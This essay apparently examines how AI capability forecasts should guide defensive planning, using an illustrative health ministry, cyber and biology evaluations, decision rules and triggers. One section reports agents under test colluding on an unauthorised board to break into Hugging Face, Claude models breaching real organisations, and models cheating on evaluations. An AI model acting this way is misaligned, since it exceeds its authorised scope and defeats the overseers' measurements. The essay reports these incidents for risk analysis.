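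Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems, and that Anthropic has cut the computer-checkable proof to 76,000 lines. If the proof stands, it is impressive evidence of AI's ability in mathematics, and it came up to 14 years before the forecast's deadline. But the median expert already thought such a result more likely than not by 2040, and one early result can't show that the panel's other dates are too late.

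Questions with a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, avoid this bias because they come due whatever happens. But they mostly concern short tasks that a program can check. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the 2025 survey's accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" support the group's early dates for human-level AI (median 2030). Yet in that survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so good benchmark forecasts didn't show whose long-range date to believe.

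How easy a task is to check may matter more than how hard it is to do. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is extremely hard to find, but a computer could verify one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, he expected the limit to be tasks that take people hours or days. Such results would give planners good grounds to move dates earlier for code and mathematics, but much weaker grounds to do so for managing a company.

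Forecasts of social effects have often predicted too much change rather than too little. The 2025 survey overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* depicted China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes errors in both directions in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which was otherwise remarkably accurate. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

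The ministry should therefore correct forecasts according to what they predict. A program can check whether an AI has broken into a network, and forecasters underestimated both Cybench scores and time horizons, so the ministry has reason to distrust forecasts that put this skill far off. The same evidence doesn't justify an earlier date for when criminals will use the skill against hospitals.

### AI systems as forecasters

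An AI system could make the forecast cheaply and update it every day. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a benchmark called ForecastBench to track how well language models predict real events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasts the statistician Nate Silver's guess that AI will match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years. A commenter objects that ForecastBench compares one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so a model could lose to the crowd and still be better than a typical superforecaster.

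Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes optimistic readings of a survey on the subject and argues for superforecasters working with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion.

Science looks harder for the models to forecast than general news. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. The paper tests six models, focusing on results that appeared after each model's training data ended. When asked which of four methods would produce an advance, GPT-5.4, the strongest model, was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether a particular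 advance would happen at all, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

The models also predicted dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's were nine and a half months late on average, and it expected a finding about opioid drugs in November 2029 that appeared in December 2025. Some of this lateness comes from the design of the test. CUSP draws its dates from advances that had appeared by March 2026, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to look late, as with the imaginary panel's ten milestones.

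Letting the models search for information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts but did not close the gap. The newest model in the test is several releases old, and later ones may do better. For now, the results suggest that the ministry could use a model to list the ways an attacker might get into its network, but should be wary of using it to predict when an attacker will succeed.

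## From measured capability to actual harm

A capability forecast might predict that a model will be able to break into a test copy of the health ministry's network, but it does not predict whether the other conditions for harm to patients will be met. Someone who wants to attack hospitals has to get hold of the model, or the model has to attack without instructions. The attack then has to work on a real hospital network, get past the hospital's defences, and do enough damage to disrupt treatment.

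### How an error at one link changes the risk

Suppose the ministry estimates the risk up to the end of 2028. The numbers below are made up, and each is the chance that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| An AI system can break into the test copies | 90% |
| It also works on a real hospital network | 50% |
| Someone willing to attack hospitals gets it | 60% |
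| The attack gets past the defences | 30% |
| The damage disrupts treatment | 50% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives a 4% chance of harm. If the capability were certain, the result would rise only to 4.5%. But if the attack had a 90% chance of getting past the defences, because nobody is watching the old network at night, the result would be 12%. The ministry could forecast the capability accurately and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of three.

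Multiplying the chances of each step works only if each chance assumes the earlier steps succeeded. A model strong enough to pass the test easily is also more likely to cope with a real network and evade its defences, so multiplying estimates based on the average model gives too low a figure. The chance of harm also rises with the number of targets. If an attack has a 1% chance of disrupting any one hospital, and attackers try it on 200 hospitals with independent results, the chance that they disrupt at least one is 87%.

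### From test tasks to real work

Some of the best data on how AI performs outside tests come from AI companies, which record how often their agents finish the work researchers give them. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compared these records with benchmark results. Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. OpenAI's agents reached the same success rate on 16-minute tasks, a figure Naam had raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

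Naam used the rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 80% success, this implies task lengths of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its real figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Much of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would cut the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation. On METR's chart for 80% success, as Naam reads it, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours, which would reduce the gap further, to about 1.5 times. That estimate is too low,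 since ten is the top of the range and OpenAI's models have improved since Mythos Preview came out, but it shows that most of the 33-fold gap is uncertain.

The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. Naam finds that the real task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI published success rates for two bands of task length, and METR's formula gives a rough idea of the horizons they imply if each band counts as a single length near its middle:

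| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% length doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% length hardly moved. Naam seems to be right that dependable performance on real work is improving slowly, but the data don't show that progress in general is slow. The table's 80% lengths are also less reliable than its 50% lengths, because they lie far below the two bands and depend on the assumed curve.

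The company data have problems that a different curve would not fix. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The same model would average 52% if researchers delegated equal numbers of these tasks and 68% if they delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task. If researchers instead hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, the average could understate the improvement.

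What counts as success is also unclear. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September charts left out uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Both suggest that real reliability is lower than the charts imply, which supports Naam. There is only one period of data for Google, so nobody can calculate a trend.

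Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project appears to have replied to Naam directly, but both had already conceded part of his argument. Naam reports that the *AI 2027* team expected a gap, possibly a large one, between benchmark times and real ones. METR (2026) had written in January that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need judgement and acknowledged in the title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

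The ministry can't simply divide every cyber forecast by 33, because an attacker doesn't need work that colleagues can build on. But real networks contain many surprises, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The ministry's test copies should therefore include the wrong passwords, forgotten servers and half-finished upgrades found in its hospitals' networks.

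### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best experiment on how test scores translate to real conditions comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do potentially dangerous laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

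Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The versions of the models they used had no safety filters, so refusals do not explain the result.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI greatly lowering the completion rate or greatly raising it. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference.

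Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the true effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. As with the 50-step break-in, counting only complete successes can miss an improvement that is already under way.

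The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists in two months. A gain of more than 2.6 times per task is unlikely. We can't assume the same of the models of late 2026, and the participants' difficulties suggest what might have changed. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could correct such errors even if its users were no better at the physical work. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. People may learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading, and models could be slower to improve at teaching those skills.

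The participants were novices working alone, so the trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist who has the manual skills and lacks only the knowledge. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a much larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, compared with using only the internet. Both results can be right, because a workable plan is only the start of the laboratory work. A planner would overestimate the present danger from the fivefold figure alone, and might conclude from the 5.2% and 6.6% alone that AI had contributed nothing.

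### Simulated attacks on networks

The link between tests and the harm the ministry fears is more direct for cyber attacks, because the whole attack happens on computers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to security tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024.

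That revision alone would have disrupted the ministry's plans. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Reaching eight hours from there takes about five doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. The ministry's two-year replacement would have finished well before models reached eight hours at the slower rate, but slightly after at the faster one.

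Both rates turned out to be too slow. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six every time. AISI does not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. It has only six tasks this long, with few human completion times for any of them, and the longest takes only 12 hours, so its suite has reached the same limit as METR's.

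The tests also understate what the models can do. AISI allows each attempt only 2.5 million tokens, so that results from different years are comparable. When it removes the cap, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of one simulation, "The Last Ones", two years after the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That later version also solved a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

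If the 32 steps were independent, a 30% success rate would mean getting each step right 96.3% of the time, and a 60% rate would mean 98.4%. This small gain in accuracy per step doubles the chance of completing all 32, and it came without a new model release. A ministry that tests each model only once, at release, could miss a change of this size.

The simulated networks are small and have no active defenders, and the attack begins with the intruder already inside, so the results don't cover how a model would get in or whether anyone would notice it. AISI says they do not show how models would perform against real, defended systems. In an undefended simulation, a failed attempt has no consequences, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders. The better the ministry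 monitors its networks, the more reassuring this is. An old hospital network with one overworked administrator may be closer to AISI's simulation than to a defended system.

AISI is now adding active defences to its simulations, which should help to answer the question. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist in real attacks, according to AI companies' own analyses.

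### When models under test attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

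In all of these cases, the attacks came from systems being tested at the companies that had built them, so no criminal had to obtain a model. The ministry's table includes a step in which someone willing to attack hospitals gets the system, but an attack can therefore happen without such a person.

People could have foreseen from capability trends that models would be able to do this. By May, anyone who read AISI's results knew that a model could take over a small simulated network. But nobody could tell from the trends that agents would attack an organisation they hadn't been asked to attack. That depends on a system's propensity, or what it tends to do, which needs a different kind of test. Testers have to leave the model in ordinary conditions and count how often it does something it shouldn't, rather than try to elicit its best performance.

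Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised break-in once in every 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of finding no attempts, yet the company could expect about 100 in a million runs. This calculation assumes that runs are independent. At Hugging Face, the agents were in contact with each other and more than half joined in, so a low rate measured in single agents might not have predicted what the group would do.

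There were some signs of the propensity. METR said the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. In February, Bengio and colleagues had warned that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, and in June cheating had left METR with three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheating was mainly a nuisance for anyone measuring capability. Although nobody had turned it into a forecast, it may have been a more useful warning of what happened in July than the time horizons were.

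Propensity can also change faster than capability, and in either direction. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after the incident to strengthen security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Better training or better isolation of the tests could make such behaviour rarer without making a model less capable. Neither would help much against a criminal who tells a model to attack, because the only tendency that matters then is the model's tendency to refuse.

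### How long before everyone has the capability

Most criminals will never have access to an AI company's unreleased models. They can use a released closed model if they get past its safeguards without the developer noticing, or they can wait for an open-weight model that is just as good. That wait is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability.

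Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months overall. On cyber tasks the lag is about four to seven months, less than the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. If time horizons double about every four months, a four-month lag means that anyone can download a model with about half the time horizon of the best closed one.

The ministry can add the lag to its earlier dates. With research at twice its old pace, a model able to break into the old networks would exist in 18 months. If the developer released it immediately, open-weight models would match it 22 to 25 months from now. The replacement takes 24 months, so it would finish between two months late and one month early. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, open-weight models would have caught up in 24 to 28 months, and the project would have been on time.

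Averages of this kind don't guarantee a delay, because criminals who steal a closed model or get around its safeguards don't have to wait. But the actual lag could also be longer than the measured one if, as Epoch AI suspects, developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more than developers of closed models do. An attack may also need a lot of computing power, and an attacker with an open-weight model would have to supply or rent the hardware. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of its simulated attacks.

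The lag helps defenders because a closed model's developer can choose who uses it first. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a group of trusted users, and AISI says that defenders have already reported significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models. For a few months, a defender with access can look for weaknesses using a better tool than most attackers have. The ministry would benefit only if somebody can fix the weaknesses the model finds. If hospital software is so old that its maker no longer issues updates, the only fix may be to disconnect the machine.

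## Turning a forecast into a time to act

The health ministry has three possible dates for when a model could break into its old networks, roughly 8, 18 and 26 months away. It has no reliable way to choose between them, but it can often decide what to do without choosing.

### When to start now

A simple rule is to start preparing now if

$$p \times a \times H > C$$

- *p* is the chance that the capability arrives within the lead time. If it is further away than that, the ministry can start later and still finish in time.
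- *a* is the share of the harm that the ministry averts by starting now instead of waiting until the capability arrives.
- *H* is the average harm if the capability arrives and the ministry starts only then.
- *C* is the cost of starting now.

Suppose *H* is $10 billion, *a* is one half and *C* is $200 million. One half is reasonable if the capability is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next two years and harm builds up evenly. A ministry that starts now would then be exposed for one year on average, instead of the two years it would face if it waited for the capability to arrive. Starting now averts $5 billion of harm if the capability arrives in time to matter, so the break-even value of *p* is $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4%.

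Two of the ministry's three dates fall within its two-year lead time. It should start even if it thinks the slowest pace is by far the most likely and gives the other two a combined chance of only 10%. Whether forecasters put *p* at 10% or 60% makes no difference to this decision.

The other numbers need as much care as the forecast, especially *H*, which is the average loss and not the worst case. In the earlier made-up chain from capability to harm, an attack disrupted treatment in only 4.5% of the cases where the capability existed. If disrupting treatment causes a $10 billion loss, *H* is $450 million and the break-even *p* rises to 89%. If nobody watches the network at night, the 4.5% becomes 13.5% and the break-even *p* falls to 30%. To decide whether to start, the ministry could learn more from checking its own night-time monitoring than from reading another forecast.

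People often argue that planners should assume early dates because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues also give the reply that premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the innovations they prevent. Taken far enough, the argument for assuming early dates would justify almost any spending. The rule guards against this only if *C* includes the harms of acting too early.

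### When it pays to wait

The rule compares starting now with doing nothing until the capability arrives. The ministry could also wait a few months for better evidence and then decide. Suppose *p* is 50%, and a three-month test will show for certain whether the capability is coming within two years. On the same assumptions about exposure, starting three months later averts $3.8 billion of harm instead of $5 billion. The expected gains for a cheap measure and an expensive one are:

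| Cost of the measure | Start now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |

Both measures pass the rule, but the ministry should start the cheap one now and wait on the expensive one. The expensive measure breaks even at a *p* of 40%, so whether the true figure is 30% or 50% would change the decision. A more precise forecast is worth waiting for when a measure is expensive and hard to undo, and when the evidence will come soon enough to affect the decision. No real test would be as conclusive as the one in this example, so waiting is less attractive than it looks in the table.

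Economists call this the option value of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, explains that an irreversible investment should generally promise more than a small expected gain before anyone commits to it. It adds a third choice, spending a limited amount on a pilot. The ministry could replace the network at one hospital first to learn the real cost and perhaps find ways to do the rest faster. The paper also notes that waiting is an option only if there will be a real decision later. If the ministry hasn't set a date to revisit the question, it is just putting off the decision.

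Harm can be irreversible too, which favours acting early. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines the same choice between waiting and acting early in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action. The paper reports that early action is usually better under realistic climate figures. AI doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the evidence and the capability both arrive quickly.

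A government that can slow a technology must also account for evidence that appears only when people build or use more of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish this learning by doing from learning by waiting. In their model, the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Going slowly preserves the option to stop, which matters because the model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down.

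Extra time helps little unless somebody uses it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. In its scenario, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17 of the 30 months available even if the company devotes all its computing to it. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the company could not meet both requirements. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements. A pause also leaves existing models in use, so part of the danger continues.

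### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers choosing between acting and waiting face the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applied the dilemma to loss of human control over AI. If progress were extremely fast and models commonly hid their real aims, waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time to prepare. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes that edition's warning that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

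Some researchers argue that policy should follow evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) responds that insisting on evidence first can make it harder to get, because transparency rules help produce it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The paper quotes an article by seventeen researchers on the other side, who ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". That is compatible with acting early on less committal measures, including those that produce evidence. Several jurisdictions have begun to require incident reports and safety disclosures, which can provide such evidence.

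The dilemma is hardest for measures that are expensive, slow and difficult to reverse. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for deciding on incomplete information when an AI system is closely connected to others, since a failure can then spread from one critical service to the next. Under the rule, these connections raise *H* and so lower the probability at which precaution is justified. But the expected harm still has to exceed the cost, and lawmakers may have no good estimate of either.

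### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing policy on any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good personal record, and that none of these is available here. Extinction has no close precedent, and no theory describes it as physics describes asteroid impacts.

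A forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates for rare events are reliable, because scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate the probability of such events. If one forecaster knew every true probability and another gave the same probabilities but never went below 1%, someone would have to score about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would come out ahead. Governments also owe the public a justification for costly restrictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a guess provides one.

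In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasts can't settle whether to adopt a policy that breaks even at 1%, because that point falls between the two medians. The ministry's break-even point of 4% was useful because it was below every estimate the ministry took seriously.

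One reader replied under the essay that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would increase the risk, as they claim. This seems right. A government that rejects a measure because of its cost is in effect treating *p* as less than *C*/(*aH*). But the reply doesn't make the published probabilities any more reliable.

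*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes a middle position and replaces the single probability with two numbers. Belief measures the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence that it won't. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could have stars too. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that half the die was hidden.

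The ministry can use the same two numbers to decide when to act. Suppose its Belief that the capability will arrive within two years is 10% and its Plausibility is 70%. The $200 million measure breaks even at 4%, which is below both numbers, so the ministry can start it. The $2 billion measure breaks even at 40%, which is between them, so the ministry should look for more evidence. This is only a rough guide, since Lohn warns that the two numbers don't always bound the probability when the evidence conflicts.

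Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as test results and economic effects, and these include a forecast of the date of a successful break-in on a test network. Their objection applies more strongly to *H*, which depends on what criminals will do.

### Where to set a trigger

Instead of relying on a date, the ministry can agree in advance to act when it observes something, such as a model finishing half of the test break-in. This trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. If capability doubles every *d* months and the work takes *L* months, then

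$$\text{trigger} = \text{dangerous level} \times 2^{-L/d}$$

The next table, also an illustration, gives the trigger as a share of the dangerous level for doubling times in or near the range of published estimates.

| Doubling time | One-month measure | 12-month measure | 24-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| 4 months | 84% | 13% | 2% |
| 3 months | 79% | 6% | 0.4% |

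Nobody knows what time horizon would be dangerous, but suppose it were 167 hours, a working month. If time horizons double every four months, the trigger for starting the ministry's two-year replacement would be 2.6 hours, which GPT-5 passed in August 2025. If they double every seven months, the trigger would be 15.5 hours, which METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed in May 2026. In both cases the trigger has already passed, so a ministry still waiting for it would start too late.

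In practice, triggers have to be lower still. If the ministry needs three months to test a new model, those months add to the lead time, and the trigger for a 12-month measure at a four-month doubling time falls from 13% to 7%. If the true capability could be twice the measured one, the ministry has to halve the trigger again, to just under 4%. If the ministry fears only attackers who use open-weight models, a diffusion lag allows a higher trigger.

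The doubling time may also be wrong. Suppose the ministry sets the 12-month trigger by assuming a doubling time of seven months, with the same testing delay, and the real figure is four. The new defence would then be ready more than six months late. If the ministry assumed four months and the real figure was seven, the defence would be ready 11 months early, which costs money but does no harm to patients. Either mistake is plausible, since AISI cut its own estimate for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 within one winter. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a single new model can jump past both the trigger and the dangerous level.

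Flood planners in London use the same logic. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows how planners for the Thames Estuary can project an indicator such as sea level forward from past records to estimate when it will reach the height at which London needs a new defence. They then subtract the time needed for design and construction to find the date by which they must decide. If the measurements change, they move the date or choose another defence. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It intends to decide the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040 and have the new arrangement in place by 2070. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow more than 30,000-fold between checks five years apart, so the ministry would have to test every important new model.

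People may also fail to act when a trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reassessing plans, and suggest AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, or AI that does more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. The ministry can reduce this problem by choosing a narrow trigger and a modest action, such as disconnecting scanners from the internet within a month.

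### Dates, triggers and defences that help on any path

Acting on dates works best for slow projects. Budgets, building work and staff training have to be scheduled, and no remaining trigger would be useful for the ministry's two-year project. But planners can become attached to one date while forecasters keep revising theirs. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners similarly prepare for an attack that is plausible and serious without first agreeing on its probability.

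The ministry could treat its three dates in the same way. In the eight-month scenario, only quick measures such as disconnection would be ready. In the 18-month scenario, the replacement would be three-quarters finished, so the order of hospitals would matter. In the 26-month scenario, almost any order would do. Starting with the most exposed hospitals is best or equal best in all three scenarios, so the ministry can choose that order without assigning a probability to any of them.

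Triggers suit measures that are quick but disruptive. Disconnecting scanners makes work harder for doctors every day, so doing it years too early would be wasteful. A trigger lets the ministry put off that disruption until the evidence appears, and it still works if every published date is wrong. A trigger requires an indicator that rises before the harm does, and someone with the authority to act on it.

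General defences need the least forecasting. Bengio and colleagues list several for cyber attacks, including a second proof of identity at login, networks divided into sections that staff can isolate, and backups kept offline. These already help against human criminals, so they may be worth their cost even if *p* is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like these, which help even if the risk from AI is negligible. It is less clear how much general defences would help if the risk is high. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. An offline backup would let a hospital restore its records, but it wouldn't prevent days of cancelled operations.

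The ministry can use a different approach for each measure. It can buy the general defences this winter, start the replacement based on the forecast dates, and be ready to disconnect if a trigger occurs.

### When a forecast changes what happens

Forecasts of AI can change what they predict because companies and governments respond to them, whereas the Environment Agency's projections don't affect the sea. Researchers call this reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip companies then adopted it as a shared plan because each expected to fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace, and this made the forecast partly self-fulfilling. An optimistic AI forecast can also help bring about the progress it predicts by attracting money and talent.

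A frightening forecast can prompt people to slow AI development. Gan describes two proposals for doing so. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting the existential risk that each leading company may take, for example to 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slower progress could gain a year or two for safety work. If a slowdown worked, the dangerous capabilities would arrive later than forecast, and the warning might look like a false alarm. The same forecasts can instead start a race. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which a government could take as a reason to hurry.

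Forecasters can partly address this by stating conditions, such as "by 2028, if no government slows development". Readers can then check whether the condition held before scoring the date. But someone still has to estimate how likely the condition is. If the ministry lowers *p* because others have promised to slow down, it is relying on promises they could drop once the alarm has passed.

The ministry's work is unlikely to affect when the capability arrives, but it could affect where criminals use it. If the defences are well publicised, criminals might attack a weaker hospital network elsewhere. If no attack succeeds, that alone won't show whether the defences worked or no one tried, so the ministry should record attempted break-ins as well as successful ones.

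## Forecasts in company safety rules and in law

The health ministry has to run its own tests to find out when a model reaches its trigger. AI companies also have triggers, which they publish in safety frameworks as capability thresholds. They can test a model months before anyone outside can use it, so an early announcement could greatly reduce the ministry's guesswork. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced reaching one of their own thresholds, so we can check how early the warnings came.

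### How a framework looks ahead

A company that tests a finished model learns what that model can already do. To look ahead, its safety framework also has to allow for the capabilities that the next few months of training will add.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* builds in a safety margin. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. It then runs easier early-warning tests, with an alert level low enough that no model should get from there to the critical level before the next round. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for a new round whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A sixfold increase takes about eight months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about five months if it grows 80-fold.

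The margin depends on an implicit forecast of how much models will improve between rounds of testing, even though it includes no date. If they improve faster than the company assumed, a model can pass both levels between one round and the next. The February 2025 version allowed for this by letting the company test more often, or adjust the alert level, when progress speeds up.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. The framework relies mostly on testing models that already exist. For AI that improves itself, one sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in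 a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because nobody could confirm it until the pace had lasted that long. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so these definitions may change.

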